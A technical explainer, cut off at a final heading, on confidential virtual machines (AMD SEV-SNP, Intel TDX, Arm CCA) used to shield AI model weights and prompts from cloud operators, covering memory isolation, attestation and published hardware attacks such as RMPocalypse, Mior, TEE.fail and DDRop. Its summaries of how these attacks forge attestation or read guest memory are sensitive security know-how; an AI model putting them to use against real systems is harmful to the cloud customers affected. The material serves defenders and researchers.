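# Confidential virtual machines for AI workloads: AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and Arm CCA

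## Why did protection move from enclaves to whole virtual machines?

In a confidential virtual machine (confidential VM), the hardware protects memory and processor state from the cloud operator that runs the machine. The main designs are AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and Arm's CCA (Confidential Compute Architecture). None of them began as an AI product, but they suit AI services because model owners want to keep their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, private from the cloud operator, and users want the same for their prompts.

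Disk encryption protects the weights in storage and network encryption protects a prompt on its way to the server, but the processor has to work on plain data, so the weights and the prompt are both readable in memory while the model runs. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* about AMD's design, lists a bug in the provider's software, a malicious insider and a stray crash dump among the ways such data can leak. The owner often cannot tell that this has happened, and anyone who copies the weights even once can run the model anywhere.

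The host is the server's own software, which the cloud operator controls. Its most powerful part is the hypervisor, the program that creates virtual machines and divides the server's memory and processors among them. The guest is the operating system and programs running inside one virtual machine. Processors have traditionally ranked software by privilege and let more privileged code read the memory of less privileged code, so the hypervisor could read every guest's memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the hypervisor still decides which virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets, but it can no longer read or change what that memory contains.

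The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Security engineers try to keep it small because one flaw anywhere in it can undo the protection. A measurement is a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the software loaded into a confidential VM. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of what the machine is running and on what platform. Typically, the guest starts from code that contains no secrets, sends its attestation to a key server, and receives the key to its encrypted disk only if the server accepts the attestation.

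### Enclaves and their limits

Intel's earlier Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which a timeline shown at the open-source conference FOSDEM dates to 2015, protect only an enclave, a region of memory inside a single program. The program asks the operating system to set aside memory, and the processor loads code and data into it and measures them. The processor then blocks all access from outside the enclave, including by the operating system and the hypervisor. The rest of the program can only call the enclave through fixed entry points and wait for an answer.

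An enclave suits a small secret handled by a small amount of code. In a signing service, for example, the private key stays in the enclave, the surrounding program passes in a document, and the enclave returns a signature. The key never appears in ordinary memory, and the code that handles it may be short enough for one team to review line by line.

An AI model has no small sensitive part to isolate in an enclave. The weights pass through the loader and the numerical libraries, while prompts pass through the web server, the code that splits text into tokens and the scheduler that groups requests. Developers have to decide which of these components belong in the enclave and then rewrite them to run there. In *Конец эпохи SGX* ("The end of the SGX era"), Antipov (2026) considers that effort justified for small critical components, but a burden on development, maintenance and portability for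 anyone deploying thousands of virtual servers.

Memory was another obstacle. The first processors with SGX reserved about 128 megabytes for all enclaves together. A language model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, needs 14 gigabytes, over a hundred times as much. An enclave larger than the reserved memory could run only if the operating system kept swapping encrypted pages in and out, which is slow. Intel later eased this limit when it brought SGX to its mainstream Xeon Scalable server processors with the Ice Lake generation. CRN's *Intel Xeon Ice Lake CPUs To Get SGX With Expanded Security Features* lists larger enclaves among the changes.

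More memory did not change how enclave programs had to handle system calls, the requests that programs constantly make to the operating system to read a file or send a packet. Because the operating system lies outside the enclave, the program has to leave the enclave for each call, let the untrusted system carry it out, then return and check the result. The crossings take time, but the checking is harder because most software assumes that the operating system returns correct results. Canarybit's *Intel SGX vs TDX*, a vendor's blog post, attributes the slow and error-prone porting of existing software to the memory limits and the peculiar programming model.

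Enclaves also made it harder for operators to move running workloads between servers. To do this without a noticeable break, the host normally tracks which memory pages have changed since it last copied them. SGX does not let the host track these changes, so the usual workaround is to stop the enclave, copy everything and restart it on the new server. The interruption grows with the amount of memory, which is a problem for workloads as large as language models.

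### What a confidential VM gives up in exchange

A confidential VM has a much wider protected boundary than an enclave. With TDX, the boundary encloses the whole virtual machine, including the guest operating system, an Intel executive told Dark Reading. System calls stay inside the boundary because the kernel that handles them is also inside. AMD's version requires changes to the guest operating system and the hypervisor but not to applications, so a customer can move a web server into it without recompiling. With TDX, the customer may only need to change a setting on the cloud provider's configuration page, according to SecurityWeek.

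Protecting a whole virtual machine makes the trusted computing base far larger than an enclave's. The guest's kernel, drivers and system libraries come to millions of lines of code, and all of it has to be secure. If an attacker breaks in through the guest's web server and takes over the kernel, memory encryption doesn't help, because the processor decrypts memory for whatever code runs inside the guest. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2024) notes that TDX adds no protection against attackers who divert a running program from its intended path, and that customers must provide this defence themselves. The paper also lists what a hostile host can give a guest, including false hardware descriptions and device settings, the wrong time and poor random numbers. Guest kernels were originally written on the assumption that the machine beneath them would supply all of these correctly.

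AMD's SEV-SNP can restore some of the enclave's advantage by dividing a guest into as many as four privilege levels. A small module at the top level can then keep its secrets from the guest's own kernel, though someone has to write that module. Microsoft uses the same levels in Azure for a "paravisor", a layer that handles SEV-SNP for an operating system with almost no support for it. Customers can therefore move old systems to confidential VMs with little effort. But the paravisor is part of the trusted computing base, and Microsoft, the cloud operator, supplies it.

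Having to trust more code is probably less of a drawback for AI than for a signing service. A model server depends on a web server, numerical libraries and many other packages, most of which would have to go inside an enclave too, so the guest kernel adds to a trusted base that is already large. SGX's small trusted base also didn't protect it from faults in the processor itself. Canarybit says researchers and practitioners found dozens of vulnerabilities in SGX. Cybernetica's *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (2025) has gone through several versions to keep up with new attacks, and since 2023 its advice has included switching off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share one processor core.

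### How the designs developed

AMD protected whole virtual machines from the start, and reached its present design in three generations. The first, plain SEV, appeared in 2017 with the first EPYC server processors. It encrypted each virtual machine's memory with its own key, so a hypervisor that read the memory got only ciphertext. A separate security processor on the chip held the keys.

Plain SEV did not fully protect a guest's registers, the small stores inside the processor that hold the values it is working on. Whenever a guest pauses and the hypervisor takes over, the processor saves the guest's registers to memory, where the hypervisor could read them under plain SEV. They might hold part of a password or encryption key. The second generation, SEV-ES (Encrypted State), encrypts the saved registers.

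Both generations concentrated on secrecy, but a hypervisor can do damage without reading anything. It can overwrite encrypted memory with garbage, make one guest address point to another address's memory, or save a copy of some ciphertext and put it back later. Suppose a guest records that a user has lost access to a file. If the hypervisor restores the older ciphertext, the guest decrypts it without error and finds that the user still has access. Memory integrity is the guarantee that a guest reads back only what it last wrote to an address, and freshness is the part of it that rules out data that was once valid but has since been overwritten.

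AMD described SEV-SNP, the third generation of its virtual machine protection, in a January 2020 white paper, *AMD SEV-SNP: Strengthening VM Isolation with Integrity Protection and More* (AMD, 2020). SEV-SNP stops the hypervisor from writing to a guest's private pages or moving them around, using a table of page owners called the Reverse Map Table. The first processors with SEV-SNP shipped in early 2021. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* describes it as the first commercial technology for x86 (the Intel and AMD processor family) to give virtual machines both confidentiality and integrity.

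Intel announced TDX in 2020 and released it with the 4th-generation Xeon in 2023. Because Intel came to market after AMD, it could include encrypted memory, protected processor state, integrity protection and attestation in the first version. Intel lists the 4th and 5th Xeon generations and Xeon 6 as supporting TDX. It promotes TDX with the same argument that had worked for AMD, that existing applications are easier to move.

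Arm followed in 2021 with CCA, which addressed a different problem. Arm processors already had a protected area called TrustZone, but only chip makers and device manufacturers could put software there, and the system often had to fix its memory size at startup. CCA lets any developer create a protected virtual machine, which Arm calls a realm, and lets it grow or shrink while it runs. The 2021 release was a specification, not a product. WikiChip Fuse's *Arm Introduces Its Confidential Compute Architecture* reported that Arm expected it to be ready for production in two to three years. AMD and Intel therefore had a long head start in the cloud.

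### Intel retires SGX

For some years Intel sold both approaches. It presented TDX at launch as an additional choice, not a replacement for SGX, and according to an undated Intel support page, it had no plans to deprecate SGX on Xeon. Intel reversed that position on 9 October 2026. The coming Xeon generation, Diamond Rapids, will be the last with SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, and Intel will support existing platforms into the early 2030s. Diamond Rapids is due in 2027 (Roach, 2026, *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*), so customers can still buy new hardware with SGX for a while.

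The move has to do with the cloud. Antipov cites the spread of TDX among providers as one of the main arguments for it: Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, IBM Cloud, Alibaba Cloud and Volcano Cloud all offer it. Intel also pointed to companies' demands for control over their data, wherever it is stored, and to AI agents that work with internal documents and databases. It wants to extend TDX to attached devices such as GPUs and add quantum-resistant cryptography. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) describes the decision as a tacit admission, nine years on, that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies. That seems fair for hosting, but the same judgment doesn't necessarily apply to the signing service discussed earlier.

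An owner who moves an application from an SGX enclave to a TDX virtual machine loses what Intel itself advertised as the smallest trust boundary on the market. Antipov warns that organisations which use SGX to verify particular software components will have to rethink their architecture and check that the new model still meets their requirements. Intel has published a guide for moving to TDX and to confidential containers, which package single applications for protected machines. But a key that used to share protected memory with only a short piece of code will now share it with an operating system. The owner can strip that system down, but not to the size of an enclave.

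In the TDX design that Cheng and colleagues describe, Intel-signed SGX enclaves help produce TDX attestations and are part of TDX's trusted computing base. Xeons after Diamond Rapids will need a replacement for these enclaves unless Intel keeps a form of SGX for internal use. Antipov says Intel is working on its attestation mechanisms.

### What the designs defend against

AMD, Intel and Arm all assume that the host is hostile. Few cloud providers set out to spy on their customers, but a single remotely exploitable bug can give an attacker control of an honest provider's hypervisor. For TDX, Cheng and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the startup firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor and the attached devices, and who can interrupt a guest at any time. Customers still have to trust the chip maker. For example, Intel publishes the source code of the TDX module, the software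 that stands between the hypervisor and the confidential VMs, but customers have to trust that the signed version matches the published one.

No design guarantees that a guest will keep running. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, so it can withhold them from a guest or shut the guest down. An operator can therefore take a model offline. The protection only limits what the operator can learn or change.

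Many side channels are outside the guarantee too. A side channel is an indirect trace of a computation, such as its timing or its use of shared hardware. *Confidential Computing with AMD SEV-SNP* (Singh, 2021), a set of AMD slides, claims protection against certain attacks that exploit speculative execution, in which the processor works ahead on a guess. It excludes other side-channel attacks. In one of these, PRIME+PROBE, the attacker fills a shared cache with data and then times its own accesses to see which entries the victim has pushed out. In another, the hypervisor makes pages unavailable and watches which ones the guest tries to access. Programmers can weaken such attacks by writing code whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. This is common in cryptography but would be very hard to do for a whole operating system.

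The vendors' threat models cover some physical attacks and exclude others. AMD covers "offline" attacks, such as a thief removing memory modules and reading them in another machine, but excludes attacks on the voltage or data buses of a running server. Intel's position is less clear. Cheng and colleagues, working from its public documents, assume that an attacker can probe buses, but add that TDX has no defence against someone who physically restores old memory contents. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University attacked recent Xeons with an interposer, a circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. Intel (2025) replied that physical attacks of this type remained out of scope. Using an interposer requires access to the inside of the server, and in a cloud data centre the people with that access work for the operator or its contractors.

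## How does each design keep the host out of a guest's memory?

All three designs combine encryption with access control. Encryption hides the contents of memory from anyone without the key, while access control stops the host from overwriting or rearranging a guest's memory. AMD's first two generations relied almost entirely on encryption, and one attack on them shows why that was not enough.

Processors handle memory in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes. A guest refers to its memory by guest addresses, and a page table translates each one into a physical address, the page's real place in the memory chips. On an ordinary server the hypervisor writes that table. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) describes a guest with two functions on separate pages. The first checks whether a user may have access and returns zero if so, while the second always returns zero. The hypervisor cannot read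 either page or write anything meaningful to it, but it can edit the page table so that the first function's address leads to the second function's page. When the guest calls the check, the second function runs instead and returns zero, so the guest lets anyone in. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because both pages use the same guest's key and neither has moved in the chips.

A host could try to replace the physical page that belongs at a guest address with a different one. AMD, Intel and Arm each stop this substitution at a different point.

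### AMD checks every translation

In AMD's design, the hypervisor keeps control of the page table, and the processor checks the result against the Reverse Map Table (RMP). The RMP has one entry for each 4-kilobyte page of memory that virtual machines may use. Each entry lists the page's owner, which may be the hypervisor, a particular guest or the chip's security processor. If the owner is a guest, the entry also lists the guest address where the page belongs.

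When a guest uses address A, the processor follows the hypervisor's page table to a physical page and then looks up that page's entry. The entry must match both the guest and the address. In the example, Y's entry lists the address of the dummy function, so the processor raises an exception and blocks the access. The processor also checks every write by the hypervisor, so the hypervisor cannot overwrite a guest's private pages. It caches the results along with the translations because checking each access from scratch would be slow.

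The hypervisor could instead use its legitimate instruction for assigning memory to guests to register a new page, Y, at address A. X and Y now both have entries for A, so the address check passes. Page validation catches this version. Each entry contains a "validated" bit, which the hardware clears whenever the hypervisor assigns a page and which only the guest can set. The guest set the bit for X when it started, but Y's bit is still clear, so the guest's access to A raises an exception. AMD explains that because the guest has already validated A, it can treat the exception as an attack by the host and shut itself down.

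Validation works only if the guest's kernel never validates the same address twice. If the kernel validated a second page for an address, the host could switch the address back and forth between the two pages, and the guest would sometimes read old data from one after writing new data to the other. AMD suggests that a guest either validate all its memory at startup and none afterwards, or keep a list of what it has validated.

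Pages that the host moves out to disk need separate protection because the table covers only memory. The security processor computes an authentication tag for each page and stores the tag and the page's guest address where the hypervisor cannot change them. When the page comes back, the security processor checks that its contents are unchanged and returns it to the same guest address.

These protections apply only to private pages. A guest also has shared pages for network traffic and other data that the host must handle. The guest's own software has to protect the contents of those pages.

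### Intel takes the page table away from the host

Intel's TDX module runs in Secure Arbitration Mode, a processor mode reserved for it, and in a range of memory that the host cannot access. The module keeps a separate, encrypted page table for each guest's private memory, and only the module can edit these tables. The hypervisor still writes an ordinary page table for the memory that the guest shares with it.

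The host therefore has no entry for A to point at Y. It can only ask the module to map Y there, and the module rejects the request because X already occupies the address. The module also tracks the owner of every physical page, so the host cannot give one page to two guests. If the host asks the module to remove X and then add Y, the module marks Y as pending. The guest cannot use Y until it accepts the page, which also fills the page with zeros. The host can therefore destroy the guest's data but cannot substitute its own. As with AMD's validation, the guest has to detect that it has already accepted this address.

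Each TDX guest has its own encryption key, held in the memory controller. The processor selects a key by a number in the upper bits of the physical address, and only the TDX module and the guests can use the numbers reserved for private memory. Cheng and colleagues describe two ways in which TDX can detect tampering. In one, called logical integrity mode, the hardware attaches one bit to each 64-byte line of memory to mark it as private. If the host writes to the line, the bit changes, and the guest's next read triggers an error that stops the guest. If the host tries to read the line, it gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext.

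The cryptographic integrity mode keeps that bit and adds a 28-bit authentication code for each line, computed with a secret key. This mode can also detect changes that bypass the processor, such as bits altered directly on the memory module. A random change has about a one in 268 million chance of passing the check. But if someone restores an old line together with its old code, the line will always pass, because the code was correct when the processor wrote it.

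### Arm divides memory into worlds

Arm's CCA divides the machine into four worlds. The host's hypervisor and ordinary virtual machines run in the Normal world, TrustZone software runs in the Secure world, and confidential VMs, called realms, run in the Realm world. A small piece of firmware called the monitor runs in the Root world and controls switches between the other three.

The Granule Protection Table, which only the monitor can change, assigns every granule of physical memory (usually 4 kilobytes) to a world. The hardware checks the table on every access, including accesses by devices, after translating the address. If the hypervisor tries to read or write a granule that belongs to the Realm world, the access fails.

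The Realm Management Monitor, not this table, separates realms from one another. It is firmware in the Realm world that does roughly what the TDX module does for Intel. It keeps the realms' page tables, and the host must request every change to them. In the example, the host first asks for Y to be moved into the Realm world and then for Y to be mapped at A. The Realm Management Monitor rejects the second request because X is already mapped at A. If the host takes X back, the firmware marks A as destroyed, and the realm must approve before anything can occupy that address again.

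Arm's minimum requirements for memory encryption are lower than what AMD or Intel provides. A CCA system must encrypt the Realm world's external memory separately from that of the other worlds, but giving each realm its own key requires an optional extension called Memory Encryption Contexts. Cryptographic integrity and freshness protection are also optional. On a processor with only the required features, two customers' realms may share a key, with only the firmware's page tables isolating them from each other. A customer would therefore need to know which of these options a particular chip includes.

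Researchers at Columbia University and Arm tried to prove this firmware correct because so much depends on it. *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li and colleagues, OSDI 2022) gives a machine-checked proof that the firmware protects the confidentiality and integrity of realms, even when a hostile host controls all memory allocation. The proof was difficult because several processor cores can change the same page tables at once, Arm processors may reorder memory accesses, and the code mixes C and assembly. It covers the firmware of that time and assumes that the hardware behaves as specified. AMD and Intel have published no comparable proof for their whole designs.

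### Why identical data produces identical ciphertext

The hardware has to encrypt and decrypt at the speed of memory, so AMD uses a scheme with no stored state. AMD (2022) describes it in its guidance for programmers. The memory controller works on blocks of 16 bytes. For a block of plain data P at physical address a, it computes

C = E(P ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a)

where E is AES encryption with the guest's key, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and T(a) is a "tweak" that depends on the address. From the second EPYC generation the tweak also depends on a random number chosen at startup. Because of the tweak, the same data at two addresses gives two different ciphertexts. But nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

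SEV-SNP does not check the hypervisor's reads against the RMP, because the designers relied on encryption to make them harmless. A hypervisor can therefore watch a block's ciphertext over time. If the ciphertext stays the same after the guest writes to the block, the hypervisor can tell that the value did not change. Once it has identified the ciphertext for a zero in that block, it can also recognise when the guest stores a zero there again.

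Changes in a guest's encrypted memory can reveal a secret key. Some signature programs go through the key bit by bit and swap two values in memory whenever the bit is one. Programmers can make this step take the same time whether or not the swap happens, so that an attacker can't learn the bit from timing. But an attacker who sees the ciphertext can still learn it by checking whether the two blocks changed. AMD advises programmers to write the result to a new location each time, or to store a random number or counter beside the secret so that the whole encrypted block changes even if the secret stays the same.

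*Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) exploits the same weakness more actively. The hypervisor can have encrypted guest pages moved to other addresses, where the same data encrypts differently, and the attack uses this to break confidentiality. AMD has issued mitigations.

Ciphertext hiding, an optional SEV-SNP feature, stops the hypervisor from reading a guest's encrypted memory. It adds access control to reads, much as Intel's private bit does. The encryption stays the same, so the feature does not protect against someone who reads the ciphertext off the wires to the memory modules.

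### Why large memories lost freshness

The processor would need a value that changes with every write, such as a counter, to produce a new ciphertext each time and to tell current data from old. It would also have to protect the counters, because an attacker who can restore an old block could restore its old counter too. The usual solution is a tree in which each level authenticates the counters below it and the processor keeps the top level on the chip.

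The first SGX processors worked this way, but they only had to cover 128 megabytes. A server with a terabyte of memory has about 17 billion lines of 64 bytes. At eight bytes each, their counters would occupy 128 gigabytes, an eighth of the memory, and a single read might require several more reads to check the tree. Researchers who developed Battering RAM, an interposer attack, told The Hacker News (2025) that Intel and AMD had left out cryptographic freshness checks so that they could protect more memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason and describes an interposer that exploits the missing checks by dropping writes.

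Access control fills part of this gap, because host software cannot put old ciphertext back into a guest's page if it cannot write to the page. Against software attackers, freshness therefore depends entirely on the RMP in AMD's design and on the TDX module and the private bit in Intel's.

### RMPocalypse and Mior break the Reverse Map Table

The RMP takes 16 bytes for every page, which comes to 16 gigabytes on a server with 4 terabytes of memory. That is far too much to fit on the processor chip, so AMD keeps the table in ordinary memory, where its own entries protect the pages that hold it. Those entries can't protect the table until it is complete, so AMD uses the security processor to keep the hypervisor out while the server is creating it.

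Schlüter and Shinde found that the security processor's barriers did not stop every write by the hypervisor during this period. A single eight-byte write could compromise the whole table. They confirmed the attack, RMPocalypse, on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, all the processor generations that supported SEV-SNP at the time.

The attack first breaks memory integrity, the only effect AMD's advisory mentions, but it also breaks confidentiality. The table protects a page of data about each guest, including whether the owner allows debugging. With the table broken, a hostile host can switch debugging on, and the security processor will then decrypt the guest's memory at the host's request, without revealing the encryption key. The researchers also replayed old register values, inserted code into a guest and faked its attestation.

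They reported the flaw to AMD in February 2025, and AMD released fixes that October, according to The Hacker News (2025). Fixes for two embedded processor families were to follow in November. Microsoft was still working on the fix for its AMD-based Azure clusters when AMD published its advisory.

A year later, *Mior* (2026), also from ETH Zurich, attacked the same table by diverting the security processor's accesses from main memory to a device that the attackers controlled. The security processor's checks passed, but part of the real table remained uninitialised, and the hypervisor could change its protections. As before, integrity failed first, and the team then used debugging to read and modify a guest's memory. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). It also worked with ciphertext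 hiding switched on, because the host was no longer trying to read ciphertext.

All the attempts were on one EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 chip. The team thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be vulnerable but could not test them. An attacker needs control of the hypervisor, a suitable device and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. An outsider who breaks into the hypervisor may not gain control of the other two, but the cloud operator already controls all three. AMD's threat model also treats the BIOS as untrusted, so Mior defeats a protection that AMD promised.

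Mior followed Fabricked, a separate attack on how Zen 5 chips route memory accesses. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* attributes Fabricked to a missing check in the security processor's firmware. RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior all corrupt the table during SEV-SNP startup, which suggests that AMD has fixed individual flaws but not yet secured the whole startup process. A proof like the one for Arm's firmware might not have caught these flaws, because they arise from how several hardware components interact.

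### Skyfall reads data inside the processor

*SKYFALL*, from a team at ETH Zurich and Google, breaks confidentiality without tampering with the RMP. Memory encryption protects data only outside the processor, because the caches inside hold it unencrypted. The attack builds on Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of AMD processor flaws disclosed in July 2025 that leak data through instruction timing. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a guest fail to start, part of the guest's saved state stays in a cache, and the hypervisor can recover it.

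The team obtained register values and a disk-encryption key from a test machine. To get the key, they changed the guest's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers, which a real attacker could not do. They say a hypervisor could instead run the guest one step at a time until the key appears. The attack also exposed decrypted microcode, the processor's internal instructions, but unlike Mior, it did not let the host alter the guest.

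AMD lists security-processor firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026. It planned to give server makers the complete platform firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior, with firmware for embedded chips to follow. Server makers provide the update to customers as a new BIOS. In a cloud, the operator has to install it, so a customer who does not trust the operator needs to check the firmware version in the attestation report.

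### Reviews of TDX

Intel TDX has had security flaws too. Google engineers spent nine months examining its first version and confirmed ten, which Intel fixed before general release. They published their findings in 2023 as the *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review*. The review is now mainly of historical interest because the TDX module has since gained large features, such as moving a running guest between servers.

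Google and Intel jointly reviewed the newer version, TDX 1.5, and reported five vulnerabilities in February 2026, which Intel fixed. The most serious let a hostile host make a guest debuggable while migrating it, and so read its memory. The result for the guest would have been much the same as with RMPocalypse. Both designs include a legitimate way to open a guest for debugging, so an attacker who can change one protected setting does not have to break the encryption.

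Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, later reported critical vulnerabilities in Intel's TDX software among more than 200 flaws that Intel and AMD disclosed that November. The module's small size and published source code make it easier to review than a hypervisor, but every guest on the server depends on it.

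## How can a customer check what is running, and can the proof be forged?

A dishonest cloud operator could start an ordinary virtual machine, tell the customer it was confidential, and read everything inside it. Attestation is meant to expose this before any secrets reach the machine.

### One exchange, from random number to model key

Suppose a company wants to run its language model on a rented server. It has stored the encrypted weights there and kept the key on its own key server. The guest virtual machine starts from software that contains no secrets.

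The key server sends the guest a random number, called a nonce. The guest creates a new public and private key pair, then asks the hardware for a report, including a hash of the nonce and the public key in its request. The hardware copies this hash into the report before signing it. Nobody could have computed this hash before the server sent the nonce, so its presence shows that the report is new. The company can use the public key to send a secret that only this guest can read.

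The key server checks the signature and the certificates behind it, then recomputes the hash from its own nonce and the guest's public key. It compares the measurement in the report with the value it expects. It rejects firmware that is too old, because a genuine server may still have a known flaw, such as the TDX module flaw that Intel (2026) said might let a hypervisor gain extra privileges. It also checks that debugging is off, since the host can read the memory of a guest in debug mode. If every check passes, it encrypts the model key with the guest's public key and sends it. The guest decrypts the key and loads the weights.

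Large services automate this check because their machines start and stop constantly. In Kubernetes, a common system for running fleets of containers, a program that asks for a secret normally presents an identity issued by the cluster's control software. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* points out that the broker handing out secrets has to trust that control software. With attestation, the broker can rely on the hardware's signature instead.

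The expected measurement is hard to obtain because the company has to calculate it from the exact firmware, kernel and startup settings that the guest will use, and any change to them produces a different hash. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* describes the same difficulty with TPMs, security chips that record what a computer loads as it starts. A fleet with several versions of its firmware and bootloader has many valid combinations. If the cloud operator supplies part of the guest's startup software, the company also needs a way to inspect that part. Otherwise it can confirm that the hash is the usual one but not what the code does.

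A matching measurement also doesn't mean the software is safe. If the expected web server has a bug, the running copy has the same bug and the hashes still match. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust in cloud confidential VMs, describes attestation as a check on the workload's initial state and the hardware beneath it. An attacker who breaks into the guest after launch doesn't change the launch measurement.

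### AMD signs with a key tied to the firmware version

AMD's security processor measures a guest's initial memory as the hypervisor loads it. In the first two generations of SEV, only the guest's owner could check this measurement, and only during launch. With SEV-SNP, a guest can request a report at any time and show it to anyone. The request passes through the hypervisor, so the guest encrypts it with a key that the security processor placed in the guest's memory at launch.

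*Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (Paradžik, Derek and Horvat, 2024) explains that the security processor usually signs the report with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key. The processor derives this key from secrets unique to the chip and from the versions of its firmware, so the key changes with every firmware update. AMD's signing key certifies the chip's key, and AMD's root key certifies the signing key. A cloud provider can instead use the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key, which comes from a seed that AMD keeps for that provider.

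The attestation report covers only what the guest contained at launch. To record software loaded later, the guest needs an additional component, such as a virtual TPM running at the guest's most privileged level.

Paradžik and colleagues built a mathematical model of the interface and checked nearly a hundred properties with an automated prover. They proved important secrecy and freshness properties but found that the encrypted messages between guest and security processor are not tied to a particular machine. A provider could exploit this weakness to convince outsiders that a guest was on a server with current firmware when it was not. They did not try the attack on real hardware. They proposed small design changes that would let outsiders detect when a guest has moved to a vulnerable machine.

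### Intel turns a local report into a quote

The TDX module measures a guest's initial memory and also gives it four registers for later measurements. Before the guest starts a component such as its kernel, it can add that component's hash to a register:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of component)

H is a cryptographic hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so malicious software that runs later can add to the record but cannot remove its own entry. The customer needs the list of components to recompute the final value.

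A TDX guest gets a local report from the module. The processor authenticates it with a secret that never leaves the chip, so only software on the same machine can check it. An SGX program called the quoting enclave checks the report and signs the contents with its own attestation key. The result, called a quote, can go to a customer anywhere. A second Intel enclave certifies the attestation key with a key specific to that processor, and Intel's certificates link the processor's key to Intel's root.

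It is still unclear what will check local reports and protect a signing key certified by Intel once SGX ends. Firmware on a separate security processor could do both, much as in AMD's design.

### Arm links two tokens

Arm divides the evidence into a realm token and a platform token. The Realm Management Monitor measures a realm's initial contents, keeps four registers for later measurements and signs the realm token. The platform token, signed with a key belonging to the chip, describes the chip and its firmware, including the Realm Management Monitor.

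An attacker might try to combine a realm token from a compromised machine with a platform token from a healthy one. To prevent this, the platform token includes a hash of the public key that verifies the realm token's signature. The customer verifies the platform token first and then checks that the realm token's key matches the hash.

Arm licenses its designs to other companies, so the certificates trace back to whoever made the chip or system, and a customer may have to deal with several manufacturers. There is little practical experience with this yet. Sakurai (2026) ran the Arm experiments in *TEE Anchor* on an emulator because no production hardware with CCA was available.

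### TEE.fail steals the signing key

A customer's checks are useless if an attacker can also sign reports. In TEE.fail, an October 2025 attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, an interposer records encrypted traffic between the processor and its DDR5 memory, the type in current servers. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so the researchers could build a dictionary matching ciphertexts to their contents. They bought their equipment second-hand and put the cost at under $1,000.

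Researchers extracted cryptographic keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP machines, SecurityWeek reported, along with attestation keys that can also be used to undermine Nvidia's protection for GPUs. AMD's ciphertext hiding, which restricts only the hypervisor, did not prevent the attack.

Intel's design is particularly exposed to this kind of theft. As Sakurai points out, the quoting enclave's attestation key is in main memory, where an interposer can get at it. Anyone who has the key can sign a report with any measurement and any nonce, even on a computer without TDX. A signer that kept its key out of main memory would block this attack, so Intel has good reason to consider one when it replaces the enclave.

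### DDRop forges the measurement itself

Battering RAM and DDRop change what the processor reads from memory. Battering RAM works on the older DDR4 memory and uses an interposer, a module that KU Leuven priced at less than 50 euros. The interposer behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch. It then redirects protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls, which lets the attacker corrupt or replay encrypted data. According to The Hacker News, this breaks both SGX and SEV-SNP.

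DDR5 has a different command format that prevents this redirection, so DDRop makes the memory module discard writes instead. The interposer causes an error on the command bus and blocks the signal that would report the error to the processor. The old data remains and still decrypts correctly, because none of these designs checks whether it is current. The parts for one device cost $159. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

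The attack on TDX starts when the host gives the TDX module a new page for a guest's page table. The module fills the page with empty entries, but DDRop drops those writes. The page keeps old ciphertext that the attacker prepared, which decrypts into entries the attacker chose. A guest that the attacker controls can then reach any physical address in the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step works every time.

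The attacker's next options depend on the TDX integrity mode. In the default mode, logical integrity, the attacker can overwrite another guest's control data, which includes its debug setting. That data is encrypted with a different key, so whatever the attacker writes decrypts to random bits, and each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debugging on. Once debugging is on, the host can copy the victim's memory in plaintext and then restore the original ciphertext. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status looks unchanged.

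The optional cryptographic integrity mode stops this, because its authentication codes expose changes made with another guest's key. It does not stop attackers from changing the control data of their own guest, because those changes are made with the correct key. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this weakness to replace the launch measurement of a guest they controlled with that of a legitimate workload. The TDX module then issued a valid report containing the false measurement.

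If the company in the earlier example received that report, it would find its nonce, a genuine signature, current firmware and the expected measurement. It would then send its model key to a machine the attacker controls.

On AMD, DDRop can make SEV-SNP guests continue with old data, but its forged attestation results are for TDX. SEV-SNP reports can also be forged, since *Mior* produced valid ones with software alone.

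### Are physical attacks out of scope?

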